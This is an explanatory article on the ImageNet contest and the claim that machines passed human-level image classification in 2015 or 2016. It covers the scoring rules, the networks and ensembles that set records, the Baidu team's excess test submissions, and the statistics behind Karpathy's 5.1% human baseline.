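# ImageNet and Human-Level Image Classification: What Benchmark Results Show About AI Progress

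## What ImageNet tests, and why the milestone is dated both 2015 and 2016

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, each labelled with something it shows. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators created it in 2009 to train and test computer programs that recognise objects. From 2010 to 2017, research teams competed in a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), to name the objects in photographs from part of the collection with the fewest errors. In February 2015, a team at Microsoft Research reported an error rate of 4.94% on the contest's test. A trained person had an error rate of 5.1% on a sample of the same test photographs, and the result became a standard example of a machine overtaking people at a task that had seemed to need human vision.

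The contest is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. The person's 5.1% is its human baseline, the human score with which they compare a system's score. Both terms are used often in discussions of AI progress, but they leave out many details, starting with where ImageNet's photographs and labels came from.

### The photographs and their labels

The class names come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the contest, reports that ImageNet had 14,197,122 photographs under 21,841 WordNet entries in August 2014. The contest used 1,000 of those entries. Researchers now usually call this subset ImageNet-1k,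 and most papers that report "ImageNet accuracy" mean accuracy on this subset.

The organisers chose the 1,000 classes so that none stands above another in the hierarchy. Because the list includes dog breeds, "dog" is not a possible answer. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, bringing the total to 120 breeds, and a system given a photograph of a dog has to pick among them. At 100 test photographs per class, about 12,000 of the 100,000 test pictures are of dogs.

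To collect photographs of a class, the organisers sent its WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. To widen the pool, they added longer queries, such as "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then looked at the pictures beside a definition of the class and voted on whether each one contained the object. Harder classes needed more votes. Five people might have to agree that a picture showed a Burmese cat, but fewer would have to agree that it showed a cat.

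Each label came from asking annotators a question such as "is there a whippet in this picture?" They were told to accept a picture however cluttered it was, and nobody asked them what else it showed. Each photograph got exactly one official label because asking about all 1,000 classes for each of the 150,000 validation and test photographs would have meant 150 million questions, which would have cost too much. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand, they found five wrong labels, a rate of 0.3%, though later audits were less favorable.

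ImageNet-1k has three parts. Systems learn from the training set, which has 1,281,167 photographs. Developers use the validation set, which has 50,000, to check their work along the way. They keep the 100,000 photographs in the test set out of training, because a system might do well on pictures it has already processed without having learned anything that applies to new ones. Since 2011 the organisers have kept the test labels secret, and teams submit their answers to a server that computes the score.

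The test photographs are new to the system, but the organisers gathered them in the same way as the training photographs, using the same kinds of queries and voting. They designed the contest to contain little distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is later used on. A pencil sketch of a whippet or a frame from a security camera at night would be a shift. A low error on the ImageNet test is therefore direct evidence only about photographs collected in the ImageNet way, and any broader claim needs further argument or experiment.

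### Three ways to score one answer

Scoring is difficult when a photograph has one official label but contains several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. Nothing in the picture shows which one the label names, so they let each system return five class names per photograph, in order of confidence, and counted the answer as correct if any of the five matched the label.

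Write $C_i$ for the official label of photograph $i$ and $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$ for the system's five guesses. Let $d_{ij}$ be 0 if guess $j$ matches the official label and 1 if it does not. Over $N$ photographs, the top-5 error is

$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d_{ij}$$

The minimum is 0 as soon as one guess matches, so wrong guesses alongside a right one cost nothing. Top-1 error looks only at the first guess:

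$$\text{top-1 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{i1}$$

Both formulas compare guesses with the one official label. Multi-label accuracy instead requires people to go back to the photographs and list every class that is really in each one. If $S_i$ is that list for photograph $i$, then

$$\text{multi-label accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_{i1} \in S_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the first guess is on the list and 0 otherwise. This is an accuracy, so higher is better, while the other two are errors.

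Suppose a search for desks returned a photograph of a desk with a laptop, a mouse and a monitor on it, so the photograph's official label is "desk". ImageNet-1k has a class for each of these four objects. Four possible answers score as follows.

| Five guesses, in order | Top-1 | Top-5 | Multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| desk, laptop, monitor, mouse, printer | right | right | right |
| laptop, mouse, monitor, desk, printer | wrong | right | right |
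| printer, desk, laptop, mouse, monitor | wrong | right | wrong |
| laptop, notebook, monitor, mouse, computer keyboard | wrong | wrong | right |

In the last row, the system's first guess names an object in plain view and its other guesses are sensible, but the answer counts as an error under the contest's rule because none of the guesses is "desk". In the third row, the system's most confident guess is an object that is not in the picture, yet the answer counts as correct under top-5 scoring.

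The organisers at first also used top-1 error and a third measure, which counted confusing two dog breeds as a smaller error than confusing a dog with a container ship. All the measures ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5. That is a good reason for ranking teams but a weaker one for judging how well a system recognises objects, because the error rates differ greatly between measures. On the validation set, the best single network in the Microsoft work of 2015 had a top-5 error of 5.71% and a top-1 error of 21.59%. The human baseline exists only for top-5, because the annotator, like the systems, could mark up to five classes per photograph.

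### The winning errors, 2010 to 2017

The table gives the lowest top-5 error in each year's contest among entries that used only the contest's own training data. The figures for 2010 to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the last two come from ImageNet's results pages for 2016 and 2017.

| Year | Team | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | 25.8% |
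| 2012 | SuperVision (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft Research | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% |
| 2017 | WMW | 2.25% |

SuperVision reduced its error to 15.3% by training on extra photographs from the wider ImageNet collection. This broke from the trend of earlier results, and the runner-up that year, which used older methods, had an error of 26.2%. SuperVision's entry was a large neural network, a program with millions of internal numbers that are adjusted during training to fit examples. By 2014 nearly every team had switched to neural networks.

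Comparing the early years of the series requires some care, since the organisers changed 321 of the classes in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still treat the years as comparable because the size of the task stayed the same. The classes and test photographs did not change from 2012 to 2014, and the error fell by a factor of 2.4 over those three contests.

With 100,000 test photographs, even small differences between systems are unlikely to be luck. To measure how unlikely, the organisers drew thousands of new samples at random from the full test set, with repeats allowed, and rescored each system on them. GoogLeNet's error stayed between 6.40% and 6.92% in 99.9% of the samples, and the runner-up's between 7.05% and 7.60%. Because these ranges do not overlap, the test shows that GoogLeNet was better on this kind of photograph with these labels. It cannot reveal systematic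 faults in the photographs or labels, since every new sample would have the same faults.

The gap between first and second place shrank from 0.66 percentage points in 2014 to 0.04 points in 2016, or about 40 photographs in 100,000. It widened to 0.23 points in 2017, the contest's last year.

### The claim of February 2015

The first published result below 5.1% came between two contests. Some months after GoogLeNet had won with a top-5 error of 6.66%, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) submitted their answers to the contest's server and scored 4.94%. Their paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, is subtitled "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification". In the text they are a little more careful, writing that, to the best of their knowledge, the result "surpasses for the first time the reported human-level performance", which they give as 5.1%.

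The reported human error rate of 5.1% came from one annotator, who had practised on the classes beforehand and was tested on a random sample of 1,500 test photographs. The network's 4.94% error rate came from all 100,000. The difference of 0.16 percentage points amounts to two or three photographs in a sample of 1,500.

The 4.94% also comes from six networks whose outputs the team combined. No single network got below the human figure, and the best had the 5.71% quoted above, on the validation photographs. Combining networks was normal practice in the contest and within its rules, so the result stands as a contest score. But it is slightly wrong to say that "a neural network beat a human at ImageNet in February 2015".

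The combined system's error rate also varied widely across the 1,000 classes. It made no top-5 errors in 113 of them, but it missed 49% of the photographs for "letter opener", 38% for "spotlight" and 36% for "restaurant". He and colleagues attribute these failures to small objects, several objects in one picture, and classes whose members look very different. The successes they show include a coucal (a bird), a komondor (a dog) and a yellow lady's slipper (an orchid). Most people would recognise these only as a bird, a dog and a flower, but the benchmark gives credit for the more specific name, and 120 of its classes are dog breeds.

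The team itself wrote that a better score on this dataset does not indicate that machine vision is better than human vision at recognising objects in general. On everyday categories, such as the 20 classes of the older PASCAL VOC benchmark, machines still made obvious errors in cases that people find trivial. The team did think the result showed the "tremendous potential" of algorithms to match people at visual recognition, a fairly modest prediction given the paper's subtitle.

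### Why the AI Index lists the milestone under 2016

The AI Index, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University, dates the milestone to 2016 in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019). The report lists ImageNet next to the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, in a timeline of cases in which AI had reached or beaten human-level performance. A shorter version of the timeline appeared in the survey's first edition, in 2017. According to the ImageNet entry, the error rate had fallen from 28% in 2010 to "less than 3%", against a human figure of about 5%.

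The same report's section on image classification, about twenty pages earlier, gives 2015 as the year a method first passed human performance and links to the Microsoft paper.

The two dates refer to different events. A system first scored below the human baseline of 5.1% error in February 2015. The 2016 date refers to the milestone's "less than 3%" figure, which matches the 2.99% winning error in that year's contest. The compilers most likely took the latest contest figure available to them and filed the milestone under its year. The 3% figure does not correspond to any threshold in human performance. The contest's winning error was already below the human baseline in 2015, at 3.57%, and ImageNet's results page shows that in 2016 all but five of the 52 entries trained on the contest's own data had a classification error under 5.1%.

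The one-year discrepancy matters mainly because people use such lists to measure the speed of AI progress. Anyone who plots milestones against time, or calculates how long a benchmark lasted before a system passed it, depends on the rule the compilers used for dates. Counting from the start of ImageNet's contest in 2010, the human baseline lasted five years by one date and six by the other. But the organisers only reported the 5.1% baseline in 2014, and a system passed it within months.

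Above its timeline, the AI Index warned readers "not to over-interpret these results", because the tasks are highly specific and the achievements "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks". A footnote in the image section adds that the human performance figure comes from a single person labelling images and does not represent a large population. Readers who see the milestone second-hand, as a line on a chart, rarely see either caution.

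Elsewhere, the report makes a stronger claim, that accuracy on ImageNet "can be viewed as a proxy for broader progress" in image recognition by systems that learn from labelled examples. This is consistent with the warning only if "broader" doesn't include other tasks. Even within image recognition, it takes experiments to find out whether systems with better ImageNet scores also recognise other photographs better, and nobody had run the main ones when the timeline first appeared.

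### The same figures in two White House reports

The US government cited the ImageNet results in October 2016, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field with recommendations for federal agencies. Its short history of AI states that the pace of improvement since about 2010 had surprised experts, and gives ImageNet as the only example. On "a popular image recognition challenge" with a human error rate of 5 percent "according to one error measure", the best AI error rate had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015.

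The figures are right, give or take some rounding, and the phrase "according to one error measure" correctly implies that others exist. But the reader does not learn that the human error rate was one person's, or that the measure allowed five guesses. A footnote describes the contest as asking for "an accurate description of what is depicted in each image", which is much harder than the actual task. A system is marked correct on an image if one of its five labels matches, even if the other four are wrong, and it doesn't have to describe how the objects relate to each other or what is going on.

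In its covering letter, the National Science and Technology Council claimed only that machines had surpassed people at "some aspects of image recognition". Later in the document, it warned that models with better-than-human scores on narrow tasks such as image labelling can fail in unpredictable ways. It described images that look like random noise to a person but that a trained model labels, with high confidence, as a specific object. In another footnote, it said that extrapolating from one solved task to machines with a much broader range of abilities is tempting but incorrect.

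Two months later, a follow-up from the Executive Office of the President went further. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) repeats the ImageNet sentence almost word for word, then adds that the falling error rate may let employers automate various work tasks that now require a person to understand images. It goes on to predict, without the "may", that progress on other AI challenges "will drive similar economic changes". The inference about image tasks could well be right, but the passage gives no evidence about those tasks beyond the error rates. Image tasks at work involve different cameras and categories from those in a test set drawn largely from Flickr, and some mistakes at work do far more harm than others, whereas top-5 error counts every miss the same.

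## How networks got below five percent error

The Microsoft and Google systems that first got below 5.1% were convolutional networks. These networks take in a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer slides small filters across the grid. Each filter is a square of weights, often 3 by 3 for each colour. At every position, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by those weights and adds up the results. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The sums from each filter form a new grid, called a channel. The next layer's filters slide across these channels, so later layers respond to combinations of simpler patterns. The last layer produces 1,000 probabilities, one per class, and the five most probable classes are the system's five guesses.

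A rectifier between layers, $f(y) = \max(0, y)$, replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Without such a step, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Older networks used an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. Where the curve is flat, changing the weights barely changes the output, so training slows down. The rectifier has no flat part for positive inputs.

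### Microsoft's rectifier and starting weights

Training starts from random weights. The training program takes a small batch of labelled photographs, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the labels, and works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight. More layers allow more complicated patterns but make training less reliable. The winning networks had 8 layers in 2012 and 2013 and 22 in 2014, according to He's 2016 tutorial slides, *Deep Residual Networks*. In their February 2015 paper, He and colleagues proposed two changes for networks at least this deep.

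One was a rectifier with an adjustable slope, the parametric rectified linear unit (PReLU):

$$f(y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } y > 0 \\ a\,y & \text{if } y \le 0 \end{cases}$$

With $a = 0$ this is the ordinary rectifier, but the network learns $a$ during training along with its weights. Learning one coefficient per layer (13 extra numbers in all) cut the top-1 error of a 14-layer test network from 33.82% to 32.71%. The learned value of $a$ was 0.68 in the first layer and mostly much smaller in later layers. The team's explanation is that the first layer has few filters, mostly for edges and textures, and keeping their negative responses too gets more information from them.

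The other change was a rule for the size of the random starting weights. Suppose a unit in layer $l$ adds up $n_l$ inputs $x_l$, each multiplied by a weight $w_l$. If the weights are independent of each other and of the inputs and average zero, the variance of the sum $y_l$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}[y_l] = n_l \,\mathrm{Var}[w_l]\; E[x_l^2]$$

The inputs are the previous layer's sums after the rectifier. Those sums are spread evenly around zero, and the rectifier wipes out the negative half, so $E[x_l^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}[y_{l-1}]$. Substituting gives

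$$\mathrm{Var}[y_l] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n_l \,\mathrm{Var}[w_l]\; \mathrm{Var}[y_{l-1}]$$

Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by $\tfrac{1}{2} n_l \mathrm{Var}[w_l]$. The signal keeps its size from layer to layer if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, n_l \,\mathrm{Var}[w_l] = 1$$

which means drawing the weights with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n_l}$. For a 3-by-3 filter over 256 channels, $n_l$ is 2,304 and the standard deviation is about 0.029.

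An older rule, "Xavier" initialisation, did not account for the rectifier and set $n_l \mathrm{Var}[w_l] = 1$, so each layer halves the signal's variance. The variance halves 29 times between the first and last layers of a 30-layer network, falling by a factor of $2^{29}$, or about 537 million. The typical size of the signal falls by the square root of that, about 23,000. The gradient shrinks in much the same way as it travels back, so the early layers hardly learn. When He and colleagues trained a 30-layer network, learning stalled completely under the older rule but proceeded under theirs. In a 22-layer network, the signal shrinks by a factor of only about 1,400 under the older rule. Both rules worked at that depth, though the new one started reducing the error sooner.

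Neither the new rectifier nor the new starting rule accounts for much of the record. The 30-layer network had a top-5 error of 16.59%, worse than the 13.34% of a 14-layer one, so the team stopped at 22 layers for the contest data. Among the large networks, the new rectifier lowered the top-5 error from 6.51% to 6.28%, and three more layers lowered it to 6.27%. Adding more filters to each layer, which more than doubled the computation, lowered it to 5.71%. Even the 6.51% was well below the best earlier result for one network, 7.1%. The team attributed that gain mainly to training the whole network from scratch instead of growing it from a shallower one, and the new starting rule may have helped indirectly with this.

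Last, the team combined six networks into an ensemble, which had an error rate of 4.94%. The usual method is to average the networks' probabilities for each class. Separately trained networks make partly different mistakes, so when one assigns a high probability to a wrong class, the others often assign it a low one. The widest network took three to four weeks to train on eight graphics processors, and the team had only one network of that size. The other five were considerably less accurate, and the team guessed that fewer but stronger networks would have done better.

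### Google's batch normalisation

The new starting rule gives the signal the right size at the beginning of training, but nothing keeps it there once the weights change. In the same month, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, described a way to reset the signal at every step. For a given channel, take the $m$ values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ that it produces for the current batch of photographs, and compute

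$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (x_i - \mu)^2$$

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} \qquad y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta$$

The values $\hat{x}_i$ have mean 0 and variance 1, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which let it restore the original scale where that works better. After training, fixed averages from the training data replace $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, so the output for one photograph doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

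Batch normalisation mainly made training faster. Google's existing network needed 31 million training steps to reach a top-1 accuracy of 72.2%. Adding batch normalisation alone cut this to 13.3 million. It also allowed larger adjustments at each step. With adjustments five times as large and a few other changes, the network needed only 2.1 million steps. Without batch normalisation, adjustments of that size made the weights grow beyond any number the computer could store. With adjustments 30 times as large, the network took slightly longer to reach 72.2% but achieved a higher final accuracy of 74.8%.

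Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation worked because each layer no longer had to readjust as the layers before it changed. Their direct evidence came from a small network for recognising handwritten digits, in which the inputs to a typical unit drifted less with batch normalisation than without it. The speed-up on ImageNet was measured, so it does not depend on this explanation being right.

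Google, like Microsoft, needed averaging to get below 5.1%. One network had a top-5 error of 7.82% on the validation set when it processed a single crop of each photograph. Averaging its answers over 144 crops reduced this to 5.82%, and averaging six such networks gave 4.9%. On the test set, the six networks had an error of 4.82%, or 120 fewer errors in 100,000 photographs than Microsoft's six.

### Residual connections

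The Microsoft team had now seen deeper networks do worse even when they trained without stalling, and spent the rest of the year on this problem. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) first compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers. The deeper network had a higher error on both the validation set and the training photographs. Overfitting, in which a large network fits the peculiarities of its training photographs and does badly on new ones, would not explain the higher training error.

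This is strange, because a 34-layer network could match the 18-layer one by copying its 18 trained layers and having the other 16 pass their input along unchanged. Training failed to find this solution or anything as good, even when the team trained for three times as long.

The team's remedy was to add the input of every few layers back to their output:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

Here $x$ is the input and $F(x)$ is whatever the layers compute. They now have to learn only a correction to $x$, the "residual". If the best thing to do is nothing, training can push the weights towards zero, which is much easier than getting a stack of filters and rectifiers to reproduce its own input. The addition brings in no new weights and almost no computation, so the comparison with plain networks is a fair one. The top-1 errors on the validation set were:

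| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With residual connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers the connections made almost no difference to the error. At 34 layers they reduced it by 3.5 percentage points, which made the deeper network the more accurate one. The February papers often changed several things at once, so their results are rarely this easy to interpret.

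With this problem solved, the team built networks with up to 152 layers. They kept the computation below that of a 19-layer network from the 2014 contest by having most of the filters work on fewer channels. The 152-layer network alone had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation set, lower than any earlier ensemble, when its predictions were averaged over several sizes of each photograph. With the simpler method of averaging over ten crops, its error was 5.71%.

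Even with residual connections, more layers did not always help. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, a 1,202-layer network had a training error below 0.1% but a test error of 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network. This time the team suspected overfitting.

The winning entry in the 2015 contest combined six residual networks of different depths, only two of them with 152 layers, and had an error rate of 3.57%. ImageNet's results page for that year lists a team called ReCeption second at 3.581%, a difference of 14 photographs. The third team's error rate was 4.58%.

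### New designs and averaging in 2016

The runner-up in 2016 had a new design and the winner did not. Xie, Girshick and colleagues (2016), in *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the single correction in each residual block with the sum of many small ones that run in parallel:

$$y = x + \sum_{i=1}^{C} T_i(x)$$

Each $T_i$ is a narrow stack of layers, and all $C$ have the same shape. With $C = 32$ and about the same amount of computation as before, the top-1 error of a 50-layer network fell from 23.9% to 22.2%, and that of a 101-layer network from 22.0% to 21.2%. Removing the residual connections had a larger effect, raising the error of the new 50-layer network to 26.1% and that of the old one to 31.2%. The team entered the contest as ResNeXt, the name of its design, and its ensemble scored 3.03%.

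Trimps-Soushen, from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, won with an error rate of 2.991%. On ImageNet's results page, the team lists existing designs, including residual networks and Google's Inception networks, and says it combined their outputs using each model's accuracy as its weight. The ResNeXt team improved its best ensemble from 3.124% to 3.031% by tuning only the weights of its members on the validation set. That gain of 93 photographs was more than twice the 40 that separated the two teams.

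The next table shows how much averaging networks lowered the error. The single-network figures are for the validation set and the ensemble figures are for the test set, except for Samsung's, which are both for the test set. Google's ensemble scored about the same on both sets, so mixing them should not distort the comparison much.

| System | Best single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2015 | 5.71% | 4.94% |
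| Google, February 2015 | 5.82% | 4.82% |
| Microsoft, December 2015 | 4.49% | 3.57% |
| ResNeXt, 2016 | 3.7% | 3.03% |
| Samsung (SamExynos), 2016 | 3.61% | 3.17% |

Combining networks lowered the error by between 0.4 and 1 percentage point each time. Over the same period, better designs and more computation lowered the best single network's error by about 2 points, from 5.71% to about 3.6%. Averaging therefore determined who won in 2016 and let networks beat the human error figure in February 2015 rather than some months later, but it does not explain the longer decline in error. The benefit of adding networks also shrinks quickly. Another 2016 team, DGIST-KAIST, had an error of 3.378% when averaging four networks and 3.357% with either five or six.

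Xie and colleagues noticed that many models, including their own, reached about the same error when results were averaged over crops and image sizes. This is an early sign of saturation, when a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. They attributed it to the dataset rather than the networks, and tested this by training on 5,000 ImageNet classes. The new 50-layer design beat the old one by 3.2 points on that task, compared with 1.7 points on the usual 1,000 classes. The larger gap on the harder task supports their view, at least for top-1 error.

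### Baidu's extra submissions

The number of attempts each team gets matters when 40 photographs can decide a contest. The organisers allowed two submissions a week to the test server. On May 19, 2015, a notice on ImageNet's website announced that an unnamed group had evaded the limit by opening several accounts. A second notice, on June 2, named the Chinese company Baidu. Its team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 28 and May 13, including more than 40 times in five days in March.

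The system was Deep Image. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) had described in *Deep Image* how they built a supercomputer for it and trained it on larger pictures than usual. Baidu claimed an error of 4.58%, compared with Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94% (The Register, 2015). The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with others' and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. Ren Wu, the team's leader, apologised for the "mistake" of exceeding the limit. Baidu dismissed him after an internal inquiry (AIwire, 2015), and he then denied breaking any rules and called the allegation of cheating "completely baseless".

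Extra submissions can lower a measured error without improving the system. Suppose a team has 200 equally good, slightly different versions of one system. All of them miss the same 3,600 of the 100,000 test photographs. Another 2,000 photographs are borderline, and each version has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right. A typical version then misses 3,600 + 1,000 = 4,600 photographs, an error of 4.60%.

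The number of borderline misses varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2000 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 22$. The luckiest of 200 versions will usually miss about 61 fewer photographs than average, or 2.75 standard deviations. If the team submits all 200 and reports the best, the reported error will be about 4.54%. On 100,000 new photographs, the same version's expected error is 4.60%, because its luck with the old borderline cases does not carry over.

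Under these assumptions, the gain is larger than the winning margin of 2016 but only a quarter of Baidu's claimed lead of 0.24 points over Google. A team that kept to the limit could also have made about 48 submissions in those 24 weeks, and the best of them would be about 50 photographs better than average. Picking the luckiest version therefore gives a team that breaks the limit only a small edge over one that does the same within the rules.

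The organisers pointed to a second advantage, which the calculation leaves out. A team that gets frequent results from the test server can use them to decide which methods to develop next, and small gains can add up over months. Matthew Zeiler, the head of Clarifai, made the similar point in Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) that anyone who knows the test set can tune a model to it. The organisers called the advantage from picking the best of many similar versions "small but potentially significant" and put no number on either effect, so it is unclear how much of the improvement to 4.58% was real. The Microsoft and Google results do not depend on that figure. But every team that used its two submissions a week had some of the same advantage, and researchers needed a new set of test photographs to measure how much years of this had inflated scores.

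## The human figure, and what happened when the comparison was repeated

The 5.1% error rate that these networks had to beat came from Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford University who shared office space with the contest's organisers. When GoogLeNet won the 2014 contest, he wanted to know how well a person would do on the same photographs. His account of the test, *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014), partly describes how hard it was to find anyone who could do it well.

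Karpathy first considered posting the task on Mechanical Turk, then paying undergraduates. He then tried a labelling session with colleagues from his lab, some of whom had worked with the contest's classes for a while. They kept overlooking classes. He used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list from 1,000 classes to about 100, but people still had error rates as high as 13% to 15%. Finally, he trained himself and did nearly all the labelling alone.

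### Karpathy, a second annotator and GoogLeNet

The labelling tool showed a photograph beside the 1,000 class names, each with 13 example photographs from the training set. The list grouped related classes, such as motor vehicles, and Karpathy could scroll through it or search it by text. He practised on 500 validation photographs, then labelled 1,500 test photographs at about one a minute, though he enjoyed only about the first 200. Many photographs took very little time, but identifying a breed of dog or a species of monkey could take several minutes.

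A second annotator, whom Russakovsky and colleagues call A2, practised on 100 photographs and labelled 258. The table compares each person with GoogLeNet on the photographs that person labelled.

| | Karpathy | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person and GoogLeNet both right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Only the person right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Person's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
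| GoogLeNet's top-5 error | 6.8% | 5.8% |

To check that Karpathy's lead over GoogLeNet was not luck, Russakovsky and colleagues compared 76 errors in 1,500 with 102 errors in 1,500, as if the two sets of answers came from separate samples. With $\bar{p}$ as the average of the two error rates,

$$z = \frac{0.0680 - 0.0507}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\cdot\frac{2}{1500}}} \approx 2.01$$

This gives a p-value of 0.022, the probability that Karpathy would lead by at least this much if he and GoogLeNet were really equally accurate. The test is one-sided, so it doesn't count equally large leads for GoogLeNet. Counting leads in either direction doubles the p-value to about 0.044.

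But Karpathy and GoogLeNet labelled the same photographs, so a paired test suits the data better. McNemar's test sets aside the 1,382 photographs on which both were right or both were wrong, because these favour neither side. It then asks whether the other 118 split more unevenly than coin flips would:

$$z = \frac{72 - 46}{\sqrt{72 + 46}} \approx 2.39$$

The two-sided p-value is about 0.017, which supports the conclusion that Karpathy was better than GoogLeNet on this test. The paired test gives a clearer result because Karpathy and GoogLeNet both got 30 of the same photographs wrong, when independent errors would predict about five.

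The same calculation for A2 gives $z \approx 2.83$ and a p-value of about 0.005, this time in GoogLeNet's favour. So in September 2014 GoogLeNet was reliably worse than one trained person and reliably better than another.

The networks of February 2015 are a different matter. The 95% interval for Karpathy's error, a range that allows for luck in the draw of photographs, is

$$0.051 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.051 \times 0.949}{1500}} \approx 0.051 \pm 0.011$$

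or roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. Microsoft's 4.94% and Google's 4.82% are well inside it. The networks' own figures come from 100,000 photographs and are almost exact, so nearly all the uncertainty is on the human side. Karpathy's sample doesn't seem to have been unusually hard or easy, since GoogLeNet had nearly the same error on it as on the full test set. The fair description of February 2015 is therefore a tie with Karpathy. Microsoft's 3.57% in December 2015 and the 2.99% of 2016 are below the interval, and those results did beat him.

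### One point on a curve

The interval does not measure how a different person would have done, and the choice of person mattered more than the choice of photographs. Of the 204 photographs that Karpathy and A2 both labelled, both were right on 174, only Karpathy on 19, only A2 on 6, and neither on 5. Karpathy therefore made 11 errors and A2 made 24.

Russakovsky and colleagues also counted a photograph as correct if either person had got it right. The error then fell to 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same 204 photographs, a difference of only five photographs. They took this as a hint that groups of people could do better than individuals. But this way of counting is generous, because it gives the pair up to ten guesses instead of five. A real team would have to agree on five answers, and its error would probably be between 2.4% and Karpathy's own.

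In an update on February 14, 2015, after several teams had reported results below 5.1%, Karpathy wrote: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." More effort and expertise lower the error rate, and his 5.1% was one point on that curve. He estimated from the kinds of mistakes he had made that a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3%, with 2% as an optimistic limit.

The year in which machines "passed humans" depends on which point one picks:

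| Human reference | Top-5 error | First contest winner below it |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's lab colleagues, little training | up to 13–15% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| A2, 100 practice photographs | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Karpathy, 500 practice photographs | 5.1% | 2015 (3.57%) |
| Group of experts, Karpathy's estimate | 3% | 2016 (2.99%) |
| Karpathy's optimistic limit | 2% | none by 2017 (2.25%) |

The top two rows are rough, because the trials with colleagues were informal and A2's 95% interval runs from about 8% to 16%. The bottom two are untested guesses. Even so, the plausible dates span at least four years, a long time in a contest that ran for eight. On the public web page for his labelling tool, Karpathy credited the 5.1% to "our best annotators", in the plural, which may help explain how the figure came to stand for people in general.

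### What each side got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues went through the errors on the 1,500 photographs by hand. Their main categories were:

| Source of error | GoogLeNet (102 errors) | Karpathy (76 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the picture | 24 | 12 |
| Very small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Colours or contrast altered by a filter | 13 | 0 |
| Painting, toy, statue or other abstract form | 6 | 0 |
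| Similar classes, such as dog breeds | 7 | 28 |
| Unaware that the class was on the list | – | 18 |
| Too few example photographs of the class | – | 4 |
| Wrong official label | about 5 | about 5 |

GoogLeNet also had more trouble with extreme close-ups, rotated pictures and objects that people identify by reading, such as a plain container with "face powder" written on it. It missed a quill that a person can infer from a few barely visible feathers and the grip of the hand holding it.

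Of Karpathy's 76 errors, 50 came from confusing similar classes, not knowing a class was available, or having seen too few examples. If all 13 examples of a Kelpie are black, for instance, "Kelpie" looks like the wrong answer for a brown one. Without those 50 errors, his rate would have been 1.7%, close to his optimistic limit. Training can remove many such errors without changing how well a person sees.

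*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* distinguishes performance (the score) from competence (the underlying ability). In the 18 cases where Karpathy overlooked a class, the label usually clearly fitted once someone pointed the class out. These errors lower his performance but are weak evidence about his competence at recognising objects. GoogLeNet could not overlook a class, because it gives every class a probability.

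### Five people with one guess each

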